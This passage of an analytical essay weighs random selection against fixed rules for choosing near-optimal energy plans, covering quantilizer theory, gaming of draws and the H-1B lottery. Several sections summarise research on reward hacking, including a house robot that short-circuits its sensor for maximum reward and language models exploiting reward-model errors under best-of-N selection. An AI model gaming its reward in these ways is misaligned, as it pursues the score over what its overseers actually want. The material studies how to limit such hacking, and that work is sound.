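A random draw can also spread risk across repeated decisions. If 100 utilities use the same list and the same fixed rule, and the harmful plan is equally likely to be any of the top 100, there is a 1% chance that all 100 utilities will build it. If each utility makes its own draw from the top 100 instead, it is practically impossible that all of them will build it. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

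### The same result for learning agents

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for agents that learn from rewards. In its model, an agent moves between states that each give a reward between 0 and 1. In a few corrupt states, the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and earns it the maximum reward.

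They point out that if the environment placed corrupt states at random, "randomisation would achieve nothing". They compare the problem with Quicksort, a sorting method that takes about n log n steps on average but about n² on some orderings. For a million items, that means roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. Shuffling the items first doesn't help if they already arrive in random order, but it ensures that no particular ordering is reliably bad.

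In the examples that motivated their work, the corrupt states were the ones the agent preferred, which would be an unlikely coincidence if errors were random. This is good evidence that errors can correlate with the score. It is weaker evidence that a random draw is needed, because an error that inflates a plan's score will often push that plan to the very top, and always choosing the plan at the 99th percentile would also avoid it.

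Their agent explores every state, then settles in one that it picks uniformly from those with an observed reward of at least δ. They call this quantilization, but the cut-off is a score and not a share of a base distribution, so the rule is closer to a uniform draw within a slack. Suppose at most m of N states are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all m corrupt states qualify and give no true reward, so the agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most

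1 − δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

The bound is lowest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². With 10 corrupt states among 10,000, δ is 0.968, at least 316 states qualify, and the loss is at most about 0.06. The result depends on many states qualifying. If only a dozen did and ten of them might be corrupt, the draw would offer little protection.

Under the same conditions, agents that don't randomize can lose almost the entire reward in the worst case. This includes an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true rewards and tries to correct for corruption. If it can't learn which states are corrupt, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior (the probabilities it initially assigns to each possible environment) and stays there even if the prior was badly wrong.

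### Why a definite prior removes the need for a draw

If the planner can put probabilities on the possible hidden errors, some single plan is always at least as good as any draw. Let v(a) be the expected value of plan a after she has taken those probabilities into account. A draw that picks plan a with probability S(a) has expected value

Σ S(a) v(a) ≤ max v(a)

because an average can't exceed its largest term. A draw can tie with the best plan when several plans share the highest v(a), but it can never beat it.

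A planner who knows how errors in the score are distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take the plan there. If large errors are common, that percentile might be well below the top. But small changes in the assumed distribution, especially in the chance of very large errors, can change the answer a lot. Supporters of a fixed percentile and supporters of a draw therefore disagree mostly about how far to trust this prior. A planner who trusts it doesn't need a draw, but one who wants protection against a range of priors, including ones that put the danger exactly where she would choose, has a reason to randomize.

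### When the quantilizer has the best guarantee

Taylor proved that, under certain conditions, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer. Carey restates the theorem and shows where it stops applying. Each plan a has a score U(a), where higher is better, and a hidden reward I(a), which is everything that matters but isn't in the score. Its true value is U(a) + I(a). The planner knows only that the average hidden reward under the base distribution γ is at least −k.

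Take any rule S that picks only plans with a nonzero base probability, and let 1/q be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any plan, so 1/q = max S(a)/γ(a). If no plan's hidden reward exceeds c ≥ 0, then some pattern of hidden rewards consistent with what the planner knows gives

E_S[U + I] ≤ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where Q is the quantilizer that keeps the best-scoring fraction q. The right-hand side is the value that Q guarantees, so for every rule there is a quantilizer whose guarantee is at least as good. The proof concentrates the hidden harm on the plan whose probability S raised the most. Among rules with the same largest factor, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it applies that factor to the best-scoring plans.

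Carey notes that the theorem's guarantee is especially weak for fixed choices when there is a continuum of options. In a linear grid model with a smooth base distribution, every plan has base probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a fixed choice.

This overstates the difference in practice, because a random draw protects only against flaws that differ among the plans it might pick, and a hidden flaw rarely affects just one plan. Two grids that differ by one megawatt of wind power will share nearly all their flaws. Suppose the 1,000 plans form ten families of 100, and a flaw affects either a whole family or none of it. A fixed choice then raises one family's probability from 0.1 to 1. This tenfold increase is the most a 0.1-quantilizer allows. If the 100 best plans all belong to one family, the quantilizer also picks that family every time.

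The theorem also needs an upper limit on hidden reward. Carey worked out the best guarantee for two other cases.

| Limits on hidden reward I(a) | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | The best score or the base distribution | The larger of max U − c and E_γ[U] − k |
| No limit either way | The base distribution | E_γ[U] − k |

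To see why the quantilizer loses in the middle case, suppose the cheapest plan saves €10 billion compared with the engineers' average proposal, a 0.1-quantilizer saves €7 billion on average, and k is €1 billion. If hidden losses can reach €4 billion, the cheapest plan guarantees a net gain of €6 billion, the quantilizer guarantees €3 billion, and the base distribution guarantees a loss of no more than €1 billion. If hidden losses can reach €20 billion, the worst results are a loss of €10 billion for the cheapest plan, €13 billion for the quantilizer and €1 billion for the base distribution. The quantilizer comes second or last because every plan in its top tenth could carry the full loss while large enough hidden benefits among the plans it discards keep the average hidden loss across the base distribution below k.

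If harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, the same kind of offset defeats every rule except the base distribution. Any other rule makes some plan more likely than it is under the base distribution, and another less likely. Adding an enormous harm to the first plan and an offsetting benefit to the second leaves the base average unchanged but can make the rule's expected value as low as one likes.

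A planner who cites the optimality theorem must therefore argue that plans can't be much better than their scores. If a plan in this example could have up to €1 billion of hidden benefits, such as storm resilience that the model omits, the guarantee of the 0.1-quantilizer would fall by €9 billion, more than the €7 billion it saves.

### Evidence from experiments

Carey's 2019 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, tested quantilizers on three tasks. The quantilizers beat systems trained on a misleading score in all three but did somewhat worse than imitation of human play in two. The tasks were a car that had to climb out of a valley (901 demonstrations), a hopping robot (3,835) and a pinball game (380), and Carey ran the quantilizers with five random seeds. In the car task, the misleading score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In pinball, a player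 could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

In theory, pinball was the most promising task because it was the only one in which hidden reward had an upper limit. The clear success was instead in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, where the system learned from roughly the best 38 demonstrations.

That success is weak evidence about random choice. In the hopping task, the quantilizer and the imitator moved each joint by the average of the movements that their networks predicted, without sampling. The quantilizer's advantage came from copying better demonstrations. Carey also didn't compare a quantilizer with a rule that always takes, say, the demonstration at the 99th percentile.

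More recent work studies similar rules in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model, the reward model, scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examined a softer version in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is the answer's score. When λ is near zero, all N answers are about equally likely, and when λ is very large, the rule almost always picks the top-scoring answer.

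For best-of-N and several related methods, stronger selection provably either moves average true quality in one direction throughout or reverses its direction exactly once. In the harmful case, quality rises at first and then falls. Stopping near the peak did significantly better than standard best-of-N in experiments, but finding the peak requires some answers whose true quality is known. The same tuning method can also lower N while still always choosing the top-scoring answer.

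Lowering N helps because best-of-N already includes a random draw. The model generates its answers at random, and an answer can win only if it is one of the N generated, so selection raises its probability by at most a factor of N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit in its proofs. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, a factor of 10. Under that cap, the quantilizer's pick outscores a random answer 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10.

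As a compromise, a planner can take the cheapest of ten plans that engineers independently propose from a trusted distribution, and still keep the factor of ten as a cap. The final choice is deterministic, and only the proposals are random. The cap fails if each engineer first optimizes her plan for cost, because the proposals then no longer come from the trusted distribution.

Sriraman and Block also show that a random draw can limit the loss from errors in the reward model when the list is long. Their alternative to best-of-N generates N answers, keeps the best N/M and returns one of those at random, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In their bound, the part of the loss due to reward-model errors grows with M but not with N, whereas for best-of-N it grows with N. They still expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method except where users need quality not to fall as N rises,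 because their alternative performs similarly and also needs tuning.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a toy test that resembles building the cheapest plan that passes a set of checks. In the test, 39% of candidates are safe and pass an imperfect safety check, 1% are unsafe but also pass, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe ones are more likely to have greatly inflated scores. Choosing the best-scoring candidate that passed gave an unsafe result 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. A uniform draw among those that pass would be unsafe 2.5% of the time however many candidates there were, since 1 in 40 of them is unsafe. The paper confirms that the effect disappears when no unsafe candidates pass the check, so a better check would also have solved the problem.

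The benefits of soft selection were smaller in a test on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection. With 75 candidates, the better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error. The researchers call the method a modest mitigation.

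Other methods correct the score and then take the top answer. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are unlike what the model typically produces. It works if the penalty is large for answers with inflated scores and small for ordinary good ones. But Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that methods that keep the system close to its usual answers often stop it from finding very good ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the practical objection that quantilizing takes a lot of computation relative to the advantage it brings.

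The newer work makes a stronger case than Carey's experiments did against picking the top-scoring candidate from a long list. It doesn't settle the 99th-percentile challenge, because the comparisons described here compare soft selection with picking the top scorer or with no selection. A direct test would give the same candidates to a quantilizer and a fixed-percentile rule, and include errors designed to target that percentile.

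### When a draw fails to protect

A random draw doesn't reduce the risk of harm if every high-scoring plan is harmful. If the 100 best of 1,000 plans all depend on a dam site that turns out to be unstable, a 0.1-quantilizer is certain to pick a harmful plan. Lowering q can't help, and raising it to 0.5 would reduce the risk to 20% but also let in many mediocre plans. A uniform draw within a small slack may be even more vulnerable, because the slack might contain only a handful of plans, all cheap because of the same flaw.

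Sampling among different methods can hide this problem. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, while all the other actions lead to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With ten actions, a uniform draw over actions ends in the corrupt state 90% of the time, compared with half the time for a draw over the two states. They also define an agent that samples among strategies only if those strategies earn their rewards in different states, but they say it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

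Another danger is that the planner may accept more risk to get better results. *Embedded Agency* describes the accepted risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance as it increases risk, until a possibly sudden failure. Suppose savings among the 1,000 plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, and the plan with the largest saving is harmful.

| q | Average saving | Chance of the harmful plan |
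|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.95% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 100% |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than half a percentage point to the saving and makes the harmful plan ten times as likely. A good record at q = 0.1 is weak evidence that lowering q is safe, because twenty independent draws from such lists would all avoid the harmful plan 82% of the time. At q = 0.01, they would all avoid it only 12% of the time. The planner should therefore set q according to the harm she can tolerate and not lower it just because nothing has gone wrong so far.

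The protection also weakens when a plan consists of many separate choices. If a planner uses a q-quantilizer for each of n successive choices, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and five steps, that factor is 100,000. A combination that engineers would produce once in a million projects could then have a probability of 10%, even though each step looks like something a good engineer might do. With six steps, the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

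When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it gave the example of a system that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Hundreds of aggressive trades in a row could move the market even if one alone would be harmless. The planner can avoid this problem by drawing once from a distribution over complete plans. If she has to choose step by step, she can hold the overall factor at 10 over five steps by keeping the top 63% at each step, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1, but this gives up most of the improvement in score. For choices whose harms are separate, such as the designs of 20 unconnected substations, the expected harms add up instead of multiplying.

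A related limit applies when adequate plans are very rare. If the base distribution would produce one only once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find one reliably. The cap, 1/q, is then about one billion, which is too high to offer useful protection.

### A test for a particular planning problem

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a small exact example to show that the behaviour each optimization method favours depends on where the scoring defect is. The plans that each selection rule favours also depend on this, so a planner should consider where she fears the error is before deciding that a random draw will help.

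She should name the hidden error as specifically as she can and say whether it tracks the score, tracks the selection rule or is independent of both. Then she should estimate the risk that remains after the draw, which is the share of eligible plans that contain the error, weighted by each plan's probability of being drawn.

| Hidden error | What it tracks | Would a draw dilute it? |
|---|---|---|
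| A supplier knows that the planner always builds the tenth-best plan and prices a bad plan to land there | The selection rule | Yes, if the supplier controls only a few of the plans |
| One plan ranks first because it exploits a gap in the simplified physics | The score | Yes, but a fixed choice lower down would avoid it, and testing the top plans with fuller physics might expose it |
| Every cheap plan crowds wind farms into places where residents will refuse them | The score | No, because all the eligible plans share the flaw, so the model needs a new constraint |
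| One plan has a construction fault unrelated to its cost or rank | Neither | No, because the risk is the same under every rule |

If she can't name an error, she can't answer the other two questions. The safety case for a draw then rests entirely on the worst-case guarantee, so she needs to estimate k, the average hidden harm under the base distribution, and she needs a reason to believe that no plan is much better than its score.

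## Choosing the distribution and protecting it from gaming

Both k and the probability of each possible outcome of a draw depend on the base distribution, so choosing "at random" is undefined until someone specifies that distribution. A planner who gives up the power to pick a plan therefore still has the less visible power to pick the distribution, and several distributions can look equally neutral.

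### Two uniform draws from the same plans

Suppose the near-optimal plans all have 100 gigawatts of wind power and differ only in solar capacity, which ranges from 0 to 300 gigawatts. One analyst draws the solar capacity uniformly from that range. Another draws solar's share of total capacity uniformly between 0 and 75%, which covers the same plans.

| Draw | Median solar capacity | Chance that solar exceeds wind | Chance of more than 200 GW of solar |
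|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in capacity | 150 GW | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Uniform in share | 60 GW | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 |

Both analysts can truthfully call their draw uniform. A planner who likes solar can choose the first, and one who likes wind can choose the second.

The way a model groups technologies also changes the odds. Hajikazemi and Steinke, for example, treated fixed and sun-tracking solar panels as separate technologies. If solar counts as one technology and can total anything up to 300 gigawatts, half of all uniform draws have more than 150 gigawatts. If fixed and tracking panels count separately and any mixture within that limit is allowed, three quarters do, because a large total can be split in more ways than a small one.

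Changing gigawatts to megawatts makes no difference to a uniform draw, since it stretches every part of the set equally. It does matter for methods that look for plans that are far apart. In the European model that Hajikazemi and Steinke explored, hydrogen storage could vary by 163,800 gigawatt-hours and battery storage by only 2,336. A search for very different plans using those raw numbers would mostly find plans with different amounts of hydrogen storage. Hajikazemi and Steinke rescaled each capacity to the same range to prevent this. That is sensible, but it treats the whole range of battery storage as exactly as important as the whole range of hydrogen storage, which others could reasonably dispute.

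Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that how often a value appears among generated alternatives has no relationship to how feasible or likely it is in the real world, so the number of near-optimal plans with some feature is not evidence in that feature's favour. A planner who draws uniformly therefore needs a reason to care about the quantity in which her draw is uniform.

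### Adding near-copies

If the list of plans is finite, she can avoid choosing a scale by giving every plan equal odds. Anyone who can add plans to the list can then change those odds.

Suppose a planner has 100 proposals, gives them equal base probabilities and uses a quantilizer with q = 10%. Each of the ten best has a 10% chance. The sponsor of the third-ranked plan now submits nine near-copies, which differ from it by a few metres of cable and score almost the same. The pool grows to 109, so the top tenth holds 10.9 proposals. The two better plans take two of those places, and the third design takes the other 8.9. The design's chance of being chosen is 8.9/10.9, or about 82%. The two better plans fall to about 9% each, and the plans that ranked fourth to tenth drop out. One near-copy would have raised the design's chance to 20%, and four to 48%.

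The quantilizer's guarantee still holds after this attack, but it protects very little. The design now has 10/109 of the base probability, about 9.2%, and the rule multiplies this by 8.9, which is within the cap of 10. If this is the only harmful design and its harm counts as 1, k rises from 0.01 to 0.092, and the bound on expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.92. More generally, someone who controls a share s of the base distribution and can produce top-scoring plans can win with probability s/q, or with certainty once s reaches q.

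A uniform draw within the slack is less exposed to copying. If only the ten best plans are within the slack, adding nine near-copies of the third design raises its chance to 10 in 19, or 53%. The copies lower the other plans' chances but can't remove them from the draw. With enough copies, though, the sponsor can still bring its design's chance as close to 100% as it likes.

A sponsor can also game a quantilizer by adding bad plans rather than copies of good ones. Suppose the quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of 100 plans. If the sponsor of the 15th-ranked plan adds 50 hopeless proposals, the top tenth grows from ten plans to 15, and the plan's chance of being chosen rises from zero to 1 in 15.

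A bidder could do either of these things if submitting proposals takes little money or effort. A modelling team could do the same by running extra searches around a design it prefers. A system that generates its own candidates and then draws from them largely determines each plan's chance of being chosen. None of this requires bad intent, because a search that improves one design through many small changes will leave dozens of near-copies.

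A defender of quantilizers can answer that the candidates should come from a trusted distribution and that whatever ranks them should not help produce them. If ten of 100 engineers, working independently, propose nearly the same grid, that design has about 10% of the base probability and deserves the extra weight. This answer is correct, but it only helps when the planner can keep the people or software producing the proposals from trying to influence the draw.

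### Searches that leave plans out

Most methods for finding near-optimal energy plans solve the model many times, each with a different goal, such as the most wind or the least gas. They usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, without any measure of the near-optimal plans not found.

Turan and colleagues tested search methods on a model of Switzerland in 2050 with six kinds of power plant. After each round, they compared the region of near-optimal plans that a search had found with the region it could not yet rule out, and recorded the largest gap in the capacity of any one kind of plant. Their method, ORACLE, reduced the gap to 1 gigawatt in 30 rounds and to 0.1 gigawatts in 144. None of the five established methods they tested reached 1 gigawatt in 200 rounds. Three that rely partly or wholly on random search directions reduced the gap from 40 gigawatts to about 4.5. Hop-Skip-Jump,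 the oldest method, barely reduced it.

They then looked for near-optimal designs far from anything the older methods had found. One had moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest plan from a method that first finds the minimum and maximum of each technology had a lot of wind and no solar. Someone who relied on Hop-Skip-Jump could have concluded that a system with a lot of wind can't also have much gas or solar, although all three fit within the cost limit. A lottery over either method's list of plans could not have picked these designs.

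The three better methods missed less than the gap of 4.5 gigawatts suggests. The regions formed by all blends of the plans they found were about as large as ORACLE's. Much of the gap consisted of areas that the methods had not ruled out, even though those areas contained no near-optimal plan. A planner who draws from the blends may therefore lose little, but drawing only from the plans the methods found can lose a lot, because these searches return plans at the edges of the near-optimal set and rarely a moderate one.

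Hajikazemi and Steinke's G-ORACLE is a faster version of the same method. They tested its speed but didn't test what older methods miss. On their European model, ORACLE's slowest step took more than eight hours in round 94, when the gap was still 7.7% of each technology's range. With G-ORACLE, that step never took more than seven seconds, and the gap reached their 4% target. For fixed solar panels, 4% of the range is 44 gigawatts, so a search that meets the target can still leave sizeable differences unexplored. Rounding errors in one variant sometimes made it underestimate the gap, which could make a search stop too early.

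Even a complete search doesn't give every region fair odds, because the plans it finds can cluster in some places and be sparse in others. Blending all of them with random weights doesn't solve this, since it produces nearly the same plan every time. With 263 plans and weights drawn uniformly from all those that add up to 1, the standard deviation of solar capacity among the blends is only about one sixteenth of that among the original plans. Sampling by volume, as Pedersen and colleagues did, avoids this, but Lau and colleagues note that current software can't do it beyond about ten dimensions.

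For larger problems, Turan and colleagues suggest a random walk called hit-and-run. It starts from a plan inside the region, picks a random line through that plan, moves to a random point on the line within the region, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to uniform. If the planner stops the walk too soon, the result is more likely to be near the starting point.

### Distributions learned from people

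A planner could build the base distribution by training a machine-learning system to predict what engineers would propose, but that distribution may be too narrow to be useful.

Suppose the system predicts one engineer so well that it gives plan D a probability of 99%. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer will pick plan D at least 90% of the time, even if every other plan scores better. The planner could lower q to 0.01. If every other plan does score better, the quantilizer will then never pick D, and all its choices will come from the remaining 1%. That 1% may contain the engineer's rarer ideas or the system's mistakes about her. If it contains mistakes, the distribution reflects the learning method, and a quantilizer will favor the mistakes that score best.

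The planner can widen the distribution by including many engineers and by varying things that shouldn't affect their judgement, such as the order in which they see the options. But if she varies the demand forecast, she will add plans that suit the wrong demand. Past decisions can be a poor guide when technology changes, because engineers who worked before batteries became cheap would rarely have proposed using them.

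### How employers gamed the H-1B lottery

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialized knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. When demand exceeds these limits, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), holds a lottery. Although this lottery selects people rather than plans, its history shows what can happen when entries are cheap and nothing stops entrants from multiplying them.

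Since the draw for fiscal year 2021, employers have entered by filing a short electronic registration instead of a full petition. Several employers could register the same person, and each registration counted as a separate entry. The figures below through 2024 come from USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Registration Update* (2023), and the last two rows come from Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm that reported the agency's later numbers.

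| Fiscal year | Unit of selection | Eligible registrations | Those for people with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Registration | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | Registration | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | Registration | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | Registration | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | Person | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | Person | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

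For 2024, USCIS selected 188,400 registrations, about one in four. A person with one registration had a 25% chance of selection, and a person with four had about 68%. Some people with several registrations surely had several real job offers. But USCIS suspected that employers were working together to improve their candidates' odds, even though every employer had signed a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had not done so. USCIS denied petitions and referred cases for prosecution.

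DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the lottery's unit of selection from the registration to the person. Each person now entered once, under a single passport or travel document, however many employers registered them. If the lottery selected someone, every employer that had registered them could file a petition. DHS first proposed to accept only passports, but added other travel documents after commenters pointed out that refugees and stateless people may be unable to get a passport. It also postponed a proposed ban on multiple registrations by related companies, because such registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances.

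The next draw had 38% fewer registrations, although the numbers of people and employers hardly changed. USCIS (2024) counted about 442,000 people, compared with 446,000 the year before, while the average number of registrations per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. This is strong evidence that the drop came from fewer duplicates rather than lower demand. The agency partly credits its fraud investigations, so the new rule may not explain the whole drop. The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because the number of people also fell.

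DHS has since changed the odds deliberately. Its *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in force since 27 February 2026, enters each person in the draw one to four times, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same occupation and area. If several employers register the same person, the lowest of their wage levels counts, so an extra registration can't improve that person's odds and may reduce them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that USCIS announced the end of the first draw under this rule on 31 March.

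The weights differ from the odds. If one entry has a 20% chance, four have about 59%, roughly three times as much rather than four times. A planner who publishes only the weights may therefore mislead people about the probabilities.

Weighting by wage level also gives employers something new to manipulate. Commenters warned that an employer could get more entries for the same salary by assigning a job to a lower-paid occupation or by listing a workplace in an area with lower wages. To prevent this, DHS requires the later petition to match the registration, uses the lowest wage level among a job's workplaces if there are several, and lets USCIS reject later changes that look like an attempt to gain better odds.

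The first results don't show how well these checks work. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* gives preliminary figures showing that registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600 and that only 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest wage level. But Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* quotes a lawyer who attributes higher selection rates to a new $100,000 fee that kept many employers from entering.

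The main lesson for a lottery among plans is to count designs instead of submissions. That will be harder than counting people, because there is no settled way to tell whether two wind-heavy grids are one design or two. Plans also have no right to equal treatment, so a planner can give one design more weight than another without wronging the design, although she may wrong the people it affects.

### Defences and their weaknesses

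The most direct defence is to merge near-copies before the draw. In the example with 109 proposals, this restores the original 100 and returns the third-ranked design's chance of being chosen to 10%. The planner needs a measure of difference and a threshold for merging, and both are open to dispute. Suppose one plan differs from the original by 2 gigawatts in each of six technologies, and another differs by 8 gigawatts in one. The first is closer to the original if she counts only the largest difference, but the second is closer if she adds the differences.

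A sponsor who knows the threshold for merging copies can make its copies differ by slightly more than that. Merging can also chain together plans that are very different. If plans within 10 gigawatts of each other count as copies, then 31 plans with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 300 gigawatts of solar could all merge into one. A sponsor could exploit this by submitting a plan halfway between two competitors' designs, so that they merge and lose half their combined weight. If the proposals come independently from a trusted distribution, merging them also loses information about how common each design is.

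Another option is to draw a family of plans at random and then draw a plan from that family. Extra copies of a plan then take probability only from other plans in the same family. The disagreement is then about what counts as a family. Suppose ten plans are within the slack: six based on wind (some onshore and some offshore), three on solar and one on nuclear power.

| Families, each with equal odds | Wind | Solar | Nuclear |
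|---|---|---|---|
| None (each plan has equal odds) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Wind, solar, nuclear | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, nuclear | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Renewables, nuclear | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The plans are the same in every row, but the chance of building the nuclear plan ranges from 10% to 50%. An advantage of families is that people can follow this argument and take part in it without understanding the model. The planner can also set unequal odds for the families, as long as she gives her reasons.

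Capping entries limits what any one sponsor can gain. With 100 proposals and q = 10%, a sponsor with five top-scoring entries could have a 50% chance of winning, so a planner who wants to keep every sponsor below 25% could allow at most two entries each. Sponsors could get around the cap by submitting through subsidiaries or friendly companies. Commenters raised the same worry about the H-1B lottery, and DHS answered that it groups registrations by person, so the number of companies behind them doesn't matter. A planner could similarly group proposals by design, but only if they can identify duplicates. A cap can also exclude useful variety if one team has five different ideas. To guard against filler proposals from many sources, the planner would also need to fix the number of plans that can be drawn.

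The planner can fix the distribution before anyone knows the scores, so that she cannot adjust the odds to favour a plan. If software generates the candidates, she should also fix the search method, the number of rounds and the rule for merging copies, since these determine which plans are on the list. This defence is weaker when earlier studies already indicate which designs will score well. Publishing the distribution early also gives sponsors time to design entries around it. She could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party, to be opened when entries close, but sponsors would then enter a lottery without knowing its odds.

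An independent body can choose the distribution instead. This helps if people suspect the planner of favouring someone, but a body with little technical knowledge may depend on the same modelling team for its list of plans. If that team still decides how many versions of each design to include, it keeps much of its influence. Companies with money at stake will also have a reason to lobby whoever sets the odds.

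Finally, the planner can publish how the probabilities change under other reasonable distributions. In the first example, she would report that the chance of solar exceeding wind is two in three under one uniform draw and one in three under another. The choice of distribution matters little if the results she cares about barely change. When they change this much, she can't present the draw as neutral, and she might do better to decide openly how likely a solar-heavy plan should be and set that probability directly. The comparison can still mislead if she leaves out the distributions that make her choice look odd.

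These defences protect the probabilities for a single draw, but stopping someone from repeating the draw until they like the result requires separate controls.

### How the gaming of fixed rules differs

A deterministic tie-break has no distribution to manipulate, but people can still manipulate the costs and other data it uses. For example, we can compare a rule that always builds the cheapest plan with the two kinds of draw, assuming that only the ten best of the original 100 proposals are within the slack.

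| What a sponsor does | Cheapest plan wins | Uniform draw within the slack | Quantilizer, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nine near-copies of the third-ranked plan | 0% to 0% | 10% to 53% | 10% to 82% |
| Understates the third plan's cost just enough to rank first | 0% to 100% | 10% to 10% | 10% to 10% |
| Understates the 15th plan's cost just enough to rank tenth and enter the slack | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9% | 0% to 10% |
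| Adds 50 hopeless proposals to help the 15th plan | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |

Under the fixed rule, a sponsor's small lie about cost can decide which plan is chosen, but submitting near-copies of a plan gives the sponsor almost no advantage. Submitting many variants can still help because of the optimizer's curse, but only if they differ enough for the errors in their cost estimates to be largely independent. A sponsor can also abuse the last step of a tie-break if that step depends on something the sponsor controls, such as a plan number that reflects who submitted first.

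A draw within the slack makes small lies about cost less rewarding, but a large lie can still work, because the slack is measured from the lowest cost found. If ten plans cost between €100 billion and €105 billion, and one sponsor claims a cost of €96 billion, the 5% limit drops to €100.8 billion and every competitor above that figure is excluded from the draw. The planner can prevent this by checking the lowest estimate with particular care, or by measuring the slack from a cost she has calculated herself.

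Some commenters on the H-1B lottery wanted a fixed ranking that would fill places from the highest wage level down, instead of a weighted draw. A false claim that raises a job from the third level to the fourth adds one entry in the weighted draw, but under the fixed ranking it could turn no chance of selection into certainty. Others preferred to rank by salary alone, and one argued that this would reduce the misclassification of jobs. DHS rejected the ranking by wage level because it could shut out the lower levels, and the ranking by salary because it would favour certain professions and expensive cities.

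Which rule is safer therefore depends partly on what the planner can verify. If independent engineers recalculate every cost but anyone can submit proposals, a fixed rule is harder to game. If the planner controls the list but has to accept the sponsors' own cost estimates, a random draw among the plans within the slack gives sponsors less to gain by slightly understating their costs.

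## Making the draw reproducible and open to audit

A planner can publish fair odds and then ignore them by drawing in private until she gets the plan she wants and announcing only that result. People who say that a random choice is hard to check may have this in mind, but they may want any of three things: to rerun the draw and get the same plan, to have an outsider confirm that the planner followed the stated procedure, or to have an outsider confirm that each plan had its stated chance.

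Computers often make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so the usual way to make a draw reproducible is to record the seed. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that a designer can make all of a program's random choices depend on one recorded seed, so that anyone who has the seed can replay a lottery exactly.

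Their main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the operating system with no way to reproduce them, so no one could have determined from the code alone whether an announced result was the one the program produced.

A logged seed would have allowed reruns, but the other two demands depend on how the planner got the seed.

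| What the planner publishes | Can others rerun the draw? | Can they confirm the procedure? | Can they confirm the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen plan | No | No | No |
| The plan, candidate list, code and seed | Yes | No, because she may have tried other seeds | Only what the odds would be with a fairly chosen seed |
| The same, with the list and code fixed before a public random value supplies the seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the plans on the list |

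### Why a logged seed isn't enough

If a plan has probability p in a single draw, and an operator makes m private draws, the chance that the plan comes up at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If an operator wants a result that has probability p = 0.1 and tries m = 20 seeds, she has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. Even a plan that is one of 263 equally likely candidates has a 98% chance of appearing in a thousand draws, which a computer can make from a finished list almost instantly. She can then log a genuine seed that reproduces the result she wanted every time.

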